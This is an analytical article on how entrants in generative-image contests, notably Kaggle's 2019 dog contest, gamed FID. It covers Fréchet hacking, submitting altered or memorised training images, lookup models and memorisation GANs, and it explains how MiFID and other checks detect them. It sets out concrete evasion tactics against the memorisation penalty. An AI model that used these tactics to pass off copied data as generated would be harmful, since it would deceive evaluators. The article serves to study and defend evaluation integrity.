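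Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) named the problem Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD*. In Fréchet hacking, the distance under the target network keeps falling while the pictures, or the distances under other networks, stop improving or get worse. In one of their training runs with Inception as the target, the Inception ratio fell by a further 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

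Their other demonstration is closer to something a contestant might try. They left a finished generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower the FID when added to its images. The pattern they found visibly blemished the images but improved the FID from 3.31 to 2.56. If a contest scores images with a public network, an entrant could compute such a pattern at home and paste it into the code, since a pattern for such small images takes up little space. Cutting off internet access would not prevent this, but keeping the scoring network secret might, because a pattern fitted to one network may not help under another.

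Using several public networks is a weaker defence, since an entrant can optimise for all of them together. Gao and colleagues tested a generator that had been through Yang and colleagues' tuning on three networks at once. Its FID was 0.75, far better than real validation photographs get. Under three networks left out of the tuning, it was on average 4.44 times as far from the training set as real photographs were. That ratio had been 9.07 before the tuning, so a good part of the gain carried over. Gao and colleagues then added a network that keeps learning during the tuning, to detect errors that the fixed networks miss. This lowered the ratio under the left-out networks to 2.93.

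Fréchet hacking probably caused little of the reshuffling in 2019. The sandbox kept pretrained networks out, so entrants could not easily train against Inception. They could only compare finished versions by their scores, which is far less likely to produce a model that exploits a network's blind spots. Most of the movement among honest entries probably came from ordinary disagreement between the two versions of the score. A contest today that publishes its feature network and lets entrants train freely would face a much greater risk of Fréchet hacking.

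### Other contests

Kaggle later used MiFID in a practice contest for beginners, where entrants generate pictures in the style of Claude Monet. *Kaggle Getting Started Competition* (Reinart, 2025), a notebook for a deep-learning course, sets a target of 60 or less on the contest's leaderboard.

Copying also won a contest that didn't involve images, the Hide-and-Seek challenge at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference. *Hide-and-Seek Privacy Challenge* (Jordon, Jarrett and colleagues, 2021) describes how "hiders" generated synthetic versions of intensive-care records from a Dutch database, and "seekers" tried to re-identify the real patients behind them.

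The contest judged its 16 submissions, which included GANs and autoencoders, by training predictive models on the synthetic records and measuring how accurate those models were. The winning hider took the real records and added Gaussian noise. Real records with a little noise score well on this test, just as real photographs score well on FID. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) reports the contest result and re-scores all 16 submissions.

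The re-scoring added a measure called authenticity, which a synthetic record fails if it is closer to its nearest real record than that real record is to any other real one. The winner did well on realism and on covering the variety of the real data, but it was among the least authentic submissions. A hospital that followed the contest's ranking could have released lightly disguised patient records, believing they were synthetic.

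The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoided this problem in its *2018 Differential Privacy Synthetic Data Challenge*. Every contestant had to prove that their algorithm satisfied differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the output. An algorithm that copies records with a little noise fails this requirement, because adding or removing one person's record changes the output too much. Since the proof concerned the algorithm, the organisers did not have to recognise copies in the data it produced.

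## Copied images, altered copies and lookup models

The easiest ways to copy a training set need no generative model. An entrant can submit the training photographs unchanged, alter them first, or train a network only to store and return them. Bai and colleagues found all three among the top Kaggle entries. They label altered copies "aug", for augmentation, and the storing networks "sup", for supervised mapping. They have no separate label for unchanged copies, but call submitting them "very naive".

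### Unchanged training images

The program for this strategy loads 10,000 training photographs, shrinks them to 64 by 64 pixels and saves them.

On the public leaderboard, where the training set was also the reference set, such an entry should beat even a perfect model. Suppose the copier picks $n$ of the $N$ training images at random, and a perfect model produces $n$ new photographs from the same distribution. The expected squared errors in the feature means, measured against the training set, are

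$$\text{copier: }\ \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\Big(\frac1n-\frac1N\Big)\qquad\quad \text{perfect model: }\ \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\Big(\frac1n+\frac1N\Big)$$

The copier's error is smaller than the perfect model's because the copied images are part of the reference set. With $n=10{,}000$ and $N=20{,}579$, it is about 35% as large.

Copying training images can still beat strong modern generators on FID, even when the score is computed against unseen images. In *Feature Likelihood Divergence*, Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) scored a "copycat" that outputs CIFAR-10 training images. Its test-set FID was better than that of the best models they compared, which were far stronger than the GAN that Gulrajani and colleagues had used.

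The contest's memorisation distance readily detects this strategy. It is the average feature distance from each submitted image to its nearest training image, so it is zero for exact copies. In practice it can be slightly higher, because the entrant and the organiser may crop or shrink the same photograph differently. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) shows that the resizing method alone can change FID. A search for identical files could therefore miss these copies, but a check that tolerates small differences will find them.

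### Altered copies

Entries labelled "aug" use training photographs altered by ordinary augmentation. Bai and colleagues list cropping, morphing (bending the shapes in a picture), blending and adding noise. The results look like edited photographs, with tighter framing, a stretched muzzle, graininess, or a second dog showing faintly through the first.

An entrant can make about 212 million different blends this way, one from each pair of the 20,579 training photographs. An organiser who looks only for repeated images in the upload will find none.

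#### The trade-off between distance and FID

Copies are altered to move them far enough from their sources to avoid the memorisation penalty. However, real photographs already have nearly the right feature statistics, so most alterations make FID worse. How much FID worsens depends on whether the alteration moves all the images in the same direction.

Let $d$ be the change that an alteration makes to an image's features. The average squared distance between the altered images and their sources is

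$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert d\rVert_2^2=\lVert \mathbb{E}\,d\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathrm{Cov}(d)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the part of the change that all the images share. It shifts the mean, so it adds its full value to FID. The second term is the part that varies from image to image. It affects FID only through the covariance, where a small random change adds very little.

The table works this out for one feature with mean 0 and variance 1 in the original photographs.

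| Alteration of the feature | Average squared distance from the source | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.3 to every image | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| Add or subtract 0.3 at random | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Blend with another random image, 80% to 20% | 0.08 | 0.031 |

The first two alterations move the images equally far, but the shared shift raises FID about 46 times as much. The increase from blending falls in between. Blending leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the variance, because an average of two unrelated values varies less than either value does.

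The blending row assumes that a blended picture's features are the same blend of the two original pictures' features. Real networks are not linear, and a double exposure looks unlike any ordinary photograph, so blending probably shifts the features of all blended pictures in a similar way. That would harm the score more than the row shows. Blending two dogs of the same breed in the same position should reduce the harm, and Kaggle supplied the breed labels and the rectangles needed to line the dogs up.

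#### Alterations that the features register

Adding noise, blur or compression to copied images raises FID, which worsens the score, because these changes leave the same kind of trace on every picture. Luzi, Jenne and colleagues (2023), in *Using Skew to Assess the Quality of GAN-generated Image Features*, added Gaussian noise to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. People could not see the noise until its standard deviation passed 0.015, which is about 4 of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. FID rose linearly with the noise, even at levels people could not see. In the original FID tests, Heusel and colleagues added much heavier noise, which made up at least a quarter of each pixel's value.

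Jiralerspong and colleagues tried three other almost invisible changes: a very light blur, JPEG compression at quality 90, and posterising (here, rounding each colour channel to 32 levels). They applied these to CIFAR-10 pictures from PFGM++, a generator related to diffusion models, and computed FID with the DINOv2 network, which gives much larger values than Inception. The unaltered pictures had an FID of 80. The altered pictures scored worse than those from StyleGAN-XL, a GAN with an FID of 109, and in some cases worse than those from StyleGAN2-ADA, an older GAN with an FID of 179. The effect was even stronger with Inception.

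Compression is a particularly poor choice for a contest with small pictures. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* tested it on face photographs at several resolutions and found that it raised FID more at smaller sizes.

Large crops and rotations also raised FID considerably in tests by Jiralerspong and colleagues. The researchers filled the margin around each crop with black, which gave every picture the same border. An entrant could avoid the border by enlarging the crop to fill the frame, but the dogs would then be larger than in the reference set.

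#### Alterations that the features largely ignore

Small shifts and mirroring barely worsen FID. The layer that supplies the features averages over all positions in the image, so moving a dog by a few pixels hardly changes them. Mirroring has little effect because classifiers learn to give a beagle the same label whichever way it faces.

But these alterations gain the entrant very little if the organiser measures the distance with the same network. A mirrored photograph has nearly the same features as its source, so the distance stays close to zero. Mirroring helps against an organiser who compares pixels, because it changes most pixel values.

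Warping affects some features more than others. *Compound Frechet Inception Distance for Quality Assessment of GAN Created Images* (2021) measures separate distances for low-, mid- and high-level features. In its examples, warping left the low and middle levels unaffected, while noise noticeably affected the middle level. The ordinary FID uses high-level features and responds to strong warps such as Heusel and colleagues' swirls, the mildest of which turned the centre of the picture by about 57 degrees. A gentle warp that differs from picture to picture probably raises the FID much less.

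#### Exceptions to the trade-off

Altering images doesn't always make FID worse. *FLD+* (2024) cites earlier studies in which slightly noisier images got better FID scores. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* reports that JPEG-compressing the output of a generator trained on JPEG-compressed images improved its FID from 4.00 to 3.48, probably because the real images had compression artifacts that the generator hadn't fully reproduced.

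An entrant who copies training photographs can gain less this way, because the copies already carry whatever marks the training set has. Altering them could still help a little if the organiser prepared the hidden reference set differently, but the entrant would have to guess what the difference was.

#### How much FID a copier can afford to lose

The trade-off deters copying only if escaping the penalty worsens a copier's FID by more than the copier's lead. In 2019 that lead was large. yabea's second-place GAN had an FID of about 15 under Inception, while unaltered copies start near zero. Alterations could have added 10 points to a copier's FID and still left the copier ahead, provided the altered pictures were far enough from the training set to avoid the penalty.

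Altered copies have a much smaller lead over good recent generators. On CIFAR-10, Jiralerspong and colleagues list Inception FIDs of 1.81 for PFGM++, 1.88 for StyleGAN-XL and 2.52 for StyleGAN2-ADA. Against scores this low, a barely visible blur might drop a copier several places. Altered copies therefore become less attractive as honest entries improve, at least where the training set is large enough for a good model to learn from.

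#### Recognising altered copies

Bai and colleagues call this the easiest strategy to identify and say that MiFID can generally filter it out. Stronger alterations are harder to catch. Jiralerspong and colleagues applied one alteration to a set of generated images, then gradually replaced them with training images altered in the same way, so the share of copies grew while quality stayed roughly constant. Their measure detected the copying under every alteration they tried, but less clearly when the alteration was large.

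An organiser can also compare pictures using a copy-detection network, which is designed to match a picture with edited versions of it. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) used one alongside FID to choose between models that generate embryo images.

Subtraction can also reveal a blend of training photographs. If a picture is 80% one photograph and 20% another, subtracting 80% of the first leaves a faint copy of the second. The same test on a picture the model generated itself, which only resembles a training photograph, leaves no second photograph.

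Augmentation in an entry's code proves little, because honest entrants use it too. yabea added a small amount of random noise to the real photographs during training, which made training far more stable, and also tried random crops and rotations of up to five degrees. These altered photographs were used to train the networks, whereas an "aug" entry writes them to the output folder.

### Lookup models

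A lookup model stores the training images in the weights of a neural network. The entrant numbers the images and trains the network to output image $i$ when it receives the number $i$. This is supervised learning, since every input comes with the correct answer. Bai and colleagues give one-hot vectors as an example of the input. A one-hot vector has one entry for each training image, with a 1 at the position given by the image's number and zeros everywhere else.

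#### One linear layer is enough

Bai and colleagues describe the method only in outline. The simplest network that fits their description has one linear layer, which multiplies the input by a table of weights $W$. The table has one row for each training image and one column for each colour value in a picture.

Let $e_i$ be the one-hot vector for image $i$, written as a row. Multiplying it by the table picks out a single row:

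$$e_i W = W_i$$

So the network's output for input $i$ is simply row $i$ of its weights. Let $x_i$ be the list of colour values in training image $i$. Training minimises the total squared error between the outputs and the photographs:

$$L(W)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W_i-x_i\rVert_2^2$$

Each row appears in exactly one term of the sum. The error is zero when every row of weights is a training photograph ($W_i=x_i$ for every $i$).

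Gradient descent, the usual training method, gets there quickly. With step size $\eta$, each update to a row is

$$W_i \leftarrow W_i-2\eta\,(W_i-x_i)$$

Each update multiplies the remaining error by $1-2\eta$. If $\eta=0.25$, the error halves each time. A colour value that starts 128 levels away from the correct one is a quarter of a level away after nine updates, and rounding then makes it exact.

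Training on one photograph changes only that photograph's row, so the network learns nothing about what dogs have in common. It would store pure noise or photographs of teapots equally well.

#### The storage arithmetic

The network needs one weight for each of the 12,288 colour values in each picture.

| Pictures stored | Weights | Size at 4 bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,579 training images | 252,874,752 (about 253 million) | 1.01 GB |
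| The 10,000 that an entry must submit | 122,880,000 (about 123 million) | 0.49 GB |

The network takes up four times as much space as the uncompressed pictures, because it uses four bytes per value and they use one. Training needs more memory than storage, because Adam, a common training method, keeps two extra numbers for each weight and the gradient adds a third. Training the larger version takes about 4 GB, which fits easily on the P100 processor that Kaggle provided.

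The second-placed generator had about 8 million weights, by a rough count from the layer sizes in yabea's slides. The smaller lookup model is about 15 times that size, although it does something much simpler.

An entrant could make a lookup model smaller by adding a narrow middle layer. With 10,000 pictures and a middle layer of 256 units, the two linear layers need $10{,}000\times256+256\times12{,}288$ weights, or about 5.7 million. Every output is a weighted sum of the same 256 stored patterns, so the network can no longer reproduce each picture exactly. Minimising squared error preserves large shapes better than fine detail, so the copies are blurred.

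#### FID and distance

A fully trained one-layer lookup model outputs the training photographs, so it has the same FID and memorisation distance as unchanged copies.

The entrant can turn the outputs into altered copies by stopping the training early. If $w_i$ is the random row of weights at the start, the output after $t$ updates is

$$(1-\alpha)\,x_i+\alpha\,w_i,\qquad \alpha=(1-2\eta)^t$$

This is the formula that Heusel and colleagues used to add noise to photographs. Starting weights as large as typical colour values produce noisy copies, while weights close to zero, which are usual, produce faded ones. Both change every picture in a similar way, which worsens the score more than varied changes would. The narrow middle layer has the same drawback, since it blurs all the copies.

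#### Why a lookup model can satisfy the rules

*Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* states the aim of keeping out "non-generated images". A program that copies files clearly defeats that aim. A lookup model is harder to exclude on that wording alone, because it starts from random weights, trains within the time limit on only the supplied photographs, and generates every submitted picture with a neural network.

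yabea describes the memorisation penalty as aimed at both routes, direct submission through image processing and indirect submission through a model that memorises. A written rule can cover both if it forbids reproducing training images by any method. Requiring only that a trained network produce the pictures would let the lookup model through.

#### Recognising a lookup model

Bai and colleagues say supervised mapping is easier to identify than a memorisation GAN because it lacks the structure of a typical GAN. The missing structure was good evidence in a contest where most entrants used GANs, but it is weaker evidence in general because VAEs and diffusion models have no discriminator either.

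The way the program pairs inputs with images is better evidence. A lookup model's training code always compares the output for input $i$ with training image $i$, and the input is only the number $i$. A VAE's training code also compares each output with a particular training image, but the encoder receives that image as input, and the VAE generates new images from random seeds.

An unusually long input is another clue. A one-hot input has 20,579 entries, or 10,000 if the entrant stores only what the contest requires, while GAN seeds often have around 100. The entrant can hide this by giving each photograph a fixed random vector of ordinary length and using a deeper network to map the vectors to the photographs. The program must then keep the list of vectors, or a way to recreate it, because other inputs will not reliably return a photograph.

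## Autoencoder reconstruction and memorisation GANs

Other Kaggle entrants copied the training set using standard parts of a generative model. Some passed training photographs through an autoencoder or a VAE, and others trained a generator and a discriminator to return the training set. Bai and colleagues label the first method "ae" and the second, which they call a memorisation GAN, "mgan".

### Autoencoder reconstruction

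The entrant first trains an autoencoder on the dog photographs in the ordinary way. If $E$ is the encoder and $G$ the decoder, training minimises the average squared difference between each photograph $x_i$ and its reconstruction:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert G(E(x_i))-x_i\rVert_2^2$$

The program then runs 10,000 of the same photographs through the trained network and submits the outputs. Bai and colleagues describe these as faithful reconstructions with slight compression, which helps the images avoid the memorisation penalty.

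The encoder compresses each picture into a short list of numbers called the code. If the code has 128 numbers, the decoder has to rebuild the picture's 12,288 colour values from 96 times fewer numbers, and fine details such as whiskers disappear. A longer code gives closer copies, so the entrant can adjust how far the images are from the training set by changing the code's length.

In theory, light compression raises FID very little. Suppose one feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in the real photographs, and each reconstruction minimises the expected squared error given the code. If the reconstructions keep a share $r$ of the variance, their average squared distance from the originals is $1-r$, and the FID is $(1-\sqrt r)^2$.

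| Share of variance kept | Average squared distance from the source | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| 91% | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.086 |

For small losses, doubling the distance from the training set roughly quadruples the FID, so the first small departures barely raise it. The second row matches randomly adding or subtracting 0.3, the alteration that raised the FID least in the earlier table.

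Real autoencoders probably do worse than this. They minimise pixel error, which blurs every picture, and in a feature network the blur appears as a shift shared by all the pictures. An entrant could reduce the blur by adding a discriminator to the training, so that the decoder fills in sharp but invented fur. This would help a copier because the invented fur would look realistic and also move the picture further from its source.

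A well-trained autoencoder can rebuild dog photographs it has never seen, so it doesn't need to store the training set in its weights. The copies come from the photographs the program feeds in when it makes the submission. An organiser who examined only the trained weights might therefore find nothing wrong. An autoencoder can also be far smaller than a lookup model, which has to store every picture.

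### One VAE used in two ways

A plain autoencoder is easy to rule out because it is not a generative model. A VAE is a generative model, and an entrant can make it copy training images without retraining it.

A VAE is trained to raise a lower bound on the log-likelihood of each training image. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, write the bound as

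$$\log p(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the code, $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution of codes for image $x$, $p(x\mid z)$ is the decoder's distribution of images for code $z$, and $p(z)$ is the Gaussian that random seeds come from. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the codes close to that Gaussian.

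For a small example, let a "picture" consist of two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1 over the training set. Suppose training has produced an encoder that multiplies both numbers by 0.9 and a decoder that does the same. (The encoder of a real VAE also adds some random spread, which the example leaves out.)

| | Legitimate use | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Where the seed comes from | A random draw from the Gaussian | The training picture (1.50, −0.80), passed through the encoder |
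| Seed | (−0.40, 1.10) | (1.35, −0.72) |
| Decoder's output | (−0.36, 0.99) | (1.22, −0.65) |
| Relation to the training set | Corresponds to no particular picture | A slightly faded copy of one picture |

The network and its weights are the same in both columns. The code can differ by a single line, which either draws the seed at random or computes it from a photograph. Inspecting the seeds may not help much in telling the two apart, because training has pushed the seeds computed from photographs towards the same Gaussian that random seeds are drawn from.

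Copying doesn't improve FID in this example, because the toy decoder works as well on random seeds as on encoded ones. With real photographs, the codes of the training images often fill only part of the Gaussian. A random seed can then fall outside the region where the decoder was trained and produce a smeared or malformed dog. Copying avoids the VAE's worst pictures because encoded seeds fall inside that region.

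### How a memorisation GAN is trained

In an ordinary GAN, the two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G\max_D\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

$D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image $x$ is real, and $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from seed $z$. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise the sum and updating the generator to lower it, so each network keeps adapting to the other.

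A memorisation GAN has the same two networks as an ordinary GAN but a different training procedure. The table compares the ordinary procedure with the one Bai and colleagues describe.

| Step | Ordinary GAN | Memorisation GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Images shown to the discriminator | Real and generated | Real only |
| What the discriminator learns | To tell real images from the generator's current output | To tell whether an image belongs to the training set |
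| Order of training | The two networks alternate | The discriminator first; the entrant then freezes it and trains the generator alone |
| Seeds | New random vectors at every step | A fixed list of one-hot vectors |
| Use of FID or the Inception Score in tuning | To find the settings with the best pictures | To stop many seeds from returning the same picture |
| Result | As many new pictures as the user wants | One training picture for each seed |

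As in an ordinary GAN, the generator never receives a real photograph, yet it ends up returning the training photographs.

#### What the frozen discriminator must know

If the discriminator is trained only on real images, the second term of the formula disappears, leaving $\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]$. The maximum value is 0, which a discriminator can reach by assigning every input, including pure noise, probability 1 of being real. Such a discriminator is useless as a membership test, and it can't be used to train a generator because no change to an image would raise the image's score.

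Bai and colleagues do not specify what prevents this, though they cite *Dog Memorizer GAN* (2019), a Kaggle notebook by Chris Deotte, when describing the method. Training the discriminator with noise as its examples of unreal images would not be enough. It would learn to tell photographs from noise and would then accept any decent dog photograph, so the generator could succeed without copying the training images.

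One design that would work gives the discriminator the one-hot vector $e_i$ along with the picture. For each vector it stores a picture $m_i$ in its weights, and it outputs the difference between the stored picture and the one it receives. The training would have two stages:

$$\text{first: }\ \min_{m}\sum_i\lVert x_i-m_i\rVert_2^2\qquad\quad\text{then: }\ \min_{G}\sum_i\lVert G(e_i)-m_i\rVert_2^2$$

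The first stage requires only real photographs. The discriminator can't succeed by accepting everything, because the difference is zero only when the stored picture $m_i$ equals the photograph $x_i$. In the second stage, the stored pictures stay fixed while the generator learns to reproduce them, which results in a lookup model. This design fits the published outline, but entrants may have used another.

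In any memorisation GAN, the copies can be only as exact as what the discriminator has stored, because the frozen discriminator is the generator's only source of information about the photographs. To guide the generator to a photograph, the discriminator must store nearly all its detail, far more than the short fingerprint needed to recognise it. *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, an online forum discussion, notes that an ordinary discriminator has far fewer parameters than the training data has bytes, so whatever it memorises is compressed. A memorisation GAN with a discriminator of ordinary size would therefore return somewhat degraded pictures. As with the autoencoder, slight degradation helps the entrant get past a distance penalty.

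A generator trained against a frozen discriminator can also produce images that score highly but are unrecognisable to a person. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator's next update corrects this error. Without updates, the discriminator's scores must already be reliable for every image the generator might produce.

#### Why the entrant tunes on FID

A membership test alone does not penalise a generator for returning the same photograph for every seed. If all 10,000 seeds produced the same beagle, every output would still pass. This failure is called mode collapse. Bai and colleagues report that entrants avoided it by adjusting the training settings according to FID or the Inception Score. Both scores depend on the variety of the images, so they immediately reveal a total collapse.

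The match between seeds and photographs does not have to be perfect. Suppose each of the 10,000 seeds ended up at one of the 20,579 photographs purely by chance. The expected number of different photographs would be

$$20{,}579\times\Big(1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{20{,}579}\Big)^{10{,}000}\Big)\approx 7{,}900$$

About a fifth of the submission would then be repeats. They would barely change the FID, since sampling error is already small with 7,900 photographs, so tuning only has to prevent severe collapse. If the discriminator also received the one-hot vector, each seed would have its own target and collapse would not occur. Tuning could then set how exact the copies are.

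### Why random seeds make copying hard

An ordinary GAN seems likely to memorise too. If both networks are powerful enough, the discriminator can find a difference between the generator's output and the training set until the two match, so training reaches equilibrium only then.

In *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, a 2018 workshop paper, Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow explain why GANs nevertheless do not easily memorise. They treat memorising as something the generator has to learn from examples. The generator processes a limited number of seeds during training. Even if it learns to return a training image for every one of them, it is a complete copier only if this copying generalises to the new random seeds a user later gives it.

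It is hard for a generator to produce only copies of its training photographs, because a neural network's output normally changes gradually with its input. If seeds near −1 return one dog and seeds near +1 return another, a seed near 0 normally returns something in between, which is a copy of neither. The generator could avoid such in-between pictures only by keeping its output constant over a wide range of seeds and then switching abruptly between the two dogs. With thousands of photographs and seeds of 100 numbers or more, it would need a huge number of these abrupt boundaries.

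Nagarajan and colleagues compare two quantities: the share of training seeds that return a training image, and the share of all possible seeds that do. A guarantee of memorisation has to show that the two are close for every generator the training might produce. They prove that, with high probability, the largest gap is at least of the order

$$\frac{m_{\text{data}}}{m_{\text{latent}}}$$

apart from a small error due to random sampling. Here $m_{\text{data}}$ is the number of training images and $m_{\text{latent}}$ is the number of seeds used in training. The gap is small only when the seeds far outnumber the images. By contrast, they argue that a generator can learn to make realistic new images from a number of seeds that does not grow with the training set. The difference arises because a family of generators that can store any set of $m_{\text{data}}$ images has to be very flexible. The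 behaviour of a very flexible network on the training seeds says little about its behaviour elsewhere.

The theorem limits what this method of proof can guarantee, and it rests on assumptions about how the generator responds to small changes in the data. A particular GAN might still memorise with fewer seeds, so Nagarajan and colleagues also ran an experiment with a training set of seven points arranged in a ring. They trained a GAN on a list of seeds fixed in advance until every seed returned one of the seven points, then tried new random seeds. With a short list, the outputs for new seeds formed a single blob covering all seven points. With a longer list, they formed a ring. They settled on the seven points themselves only when the list had about 50,000 seeds.

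From this they estimate that memorising takes roughly 5,000 seeds per training example, although 50,000 divided by seven is closer to 7,000. They suggest about a hundred million seeds for a training set of 50,000 examples. The estimate is only a rough guide, because a ring of seven points is very different from a collection of photographs.

At the estimated 5,000 seeds per photograph, memorising all 20,579 dogs would take about 103 million seeds. yabea trained the contest's second-placed GAN for 50,000 steps with 64 images in each batch, which is about 3.2 million seeds, or 3% of that number. If the estimate is even roughly right, a GAN that wasn't built to memorise could not have memorised the whole training set within nine hours, though its images could still have drifted towards some of the photographs.

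Other evidence also suggests that ordinary GANs don't easily memorise. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) searches a generator's seeds for the output closest to a given face photograph. Comparing the reconstruction errors for training and unseen faces revealed no overfitting in ordinary GANs, but readily revealed it in GLO, a generator trained without a discriminator.

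Longer training weakens this protection, because every step brings new seeds. A second theorem by Nagarajan and colleagues shows that memorisation strengthens as the number of seeds grows. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 proof by Yang and E that, in the long run, the distribution a GAN learns either fails to settle or approaches the training set. If training stops early enough, the GAN can produce good pictures before then.

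### A fixed list of seeds removes the obstacle

A contest entry needs only 10,000 pictures, so an entrant can fix 10,000 seeds in advance, train the generator on them and submit the outputs. What the generator would produce from any other seed doesn't affect the entry. In the ring experiment, the fixed seeds reproduced the seven training points even when the generator had trained on far too few seeds for new ones to do so.

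One-hot vectors make the task easier still. Random seeds all use the same first-layer weights, so an update that improves the picture for one seed can spoil the picture for another. Each one-hot vector selects its own row of those weights, as in a lookup model, which reduces this interference.

The fixed list of seeds may be enough even without the unusual treatment of the discriminator. Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, trained GANs in the ordinary alternating way but with 12,800 training images and the same number of fixed seeds, each a random vector of 512 numbers. The training images were 32 by 32 pixels and came from three collections, which were house numbers, CIFAR-10 and faces. For a sample of 200 generated pictures, they measured the average pixel difference from the nearest training image on a scale of 0 to 255.

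| Training | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed seeds, 3,200 images per batch | 1.55 | 4.90 | 6.39 |
| Fixed seeds, 50 images per batch | 9.06 | 28.31 | 32.84 |
| Fixed seeds with noise added, 3,200 per batch | 6.09 | 34.39 | 35.56 |

The generated pictures in the first row are nearly indistinguishable from training images. The generators also covered almost the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, the average difference between a training image and its nearest generated picture was 4.88.

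The third row supports the explanation based on seeds. The researchers added fresh random noise to each fixed seed at every training step, so the generator trained on many seeds near each original. After the same number of steps, it no longer copied CIFAR-10 pictures and faces exactly, even though the researchers made their test pictures from the original seeds without noise. More training might have brought some of the copying back, as the theory of Nagarajan and colleagues would predict. The house numbers changed much less, perhaps because they are simpler and often resemble one another.

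The second row may explain why an entrant would still prefer a frozen discriminator. With small batches, each update depends on a small random sample of the images, and the copies become much less exact. Training with batches of 3,200 images at the contest's larger size would have been hard to finish in nine hours on one processor. But an entrant today with more computing power could train a copier whose code looks like an ordinary GAN's except for the list of seeds.

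A fixed list of seeds does not prove cheating, because Nagarajan and colleagues suggest training on a limited list to prevent memorisation. If the list is short, the generator copies training pictures when given the listed seeds but makes new pictures from fresh ones. An honest entrant who followed this advice would submit pictures made from fresh seeds, while a copier would submit pictures made from the listed ones.

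### Should a memorisation GAN be allowed?

After a long debate, the organisers banned memorisation GANs despite their top-tier FIDs. Bai and colleagues do not record the arguments, but both sides had a reasonable case.

Defenders of memorisation GANs could point out that *Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* describes the contest as "open for all generative models". Like a lookup model, a memorisation GAN trains inside the sandbox on only the supplied photographs, and its generator never receives a real one. The paper also lists a memorisation penalty as part of the score, alongside quality and diversity, so an entry arguably competed on the announced terms whether or not it incurred the penalty.

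They could also argue that no clear line separates a memorisation GAN from an ordinary one. Reproducing the training set also best satisfies an ordinary GAN's objective, and it is mostly limited training and random seeds that prevent this. If entrants may choose the number of steps and the size of the network, it isn't obvious why they shouldn't choose the seeds too.

The case for a ban is that the contest is meant for models that produce new pictures, and a memorisation GAN produces none. It can return a picture for an additional one-hot vector only if the entrant supplies another photograph. Bai and colleagues conclude that a model can look generative without being so "in the true sense". The prizes are another reason for a ban, since every copier in the top five would have displaced somebody who had built a working model.

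The entrants also had some warning. One entrant, yabea, understood the penalty to cover models that memorise. The organisers announced during the contest that they would review code, and Bai and colleagues give intentional memorisation as an example of a rule violation. But the length of the debate suggests that the rules had not settled this case clearly in advance.

On balance, the ban was right. The argument that no clear line exists is sound for GANs in general but weak for these entries. Using a discriminator given only real images and one seed for each photograph has no evident purpose except to reproduce the training set, and both choices are visible in the code. The argument about the announced terms is better, but it is more a reason to write clearer rules for the next contest than to award prizes for copied images.

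A rule against designs intended to memorise still leaves one difficult case, in which an entrant deliberately trains an ordinary GAN with random seeds for far too long. The code would differ from a legitimate entry's only in the number of steps. By the rough estimate above, this would have taken about 30 times as many seeds as yabea's run, so the nine-hour limit probably excluded it in 2019, but a contest with a generous computing budget could not rely on compute limits to prevent it.

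## Screening entries by their distance to the training set

The Kaggle organisers received hundreds of submissions a day, so they needed an automatic check for copying that took little computing time. They built MiFID from the feature network that FID already used.

### How MiFID works

The software computes an entry's MiFID in five steps:

1. It runs all the generated images and all the training images through the feature network.
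2. For each generated image, it finds the training image at the smallest cosine distance.
3. It averages these smallest distances over the whole entry. The average is the memorisation distance, $s$.
4. It compares $s$ with a threshold, $\tau$.
5. If $s$ is below $\tau$, it multiplies the FID by $1/s$. Otherwise it leaves the FID alone.

Bai and colleagues define the memorisation distance as

$$s=\frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{g\in S_g}\ \min_{t\in S_t}\left(1-\frac{|\langle g,t\rangle|}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}\right)$$

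and the score as

$$\mathrm{MiFID}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\mathrm{FID}}{s+\epsilon} & \text{if } s<\tau\\[2mm] \mathrm{FID} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$S_g$ holds the features of the generated images and $S_t$ those of the training images. The fraction in the first formula is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. Suppose a generated image has the features (3, 4) and a training image has (4, 3). The products of matching entries sum to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is $24/25=0.96$ and the distance is $1-0.96=0.04$. Identical images are at distance 0. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero.

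Bai and colleagues chose cosine distance because it is quick to compute and has a fixed range. Screening one entry requires about 206 million comparisons (10,000 generated images times 20,579 training images), which a computer can do as one large matrix multiplication.

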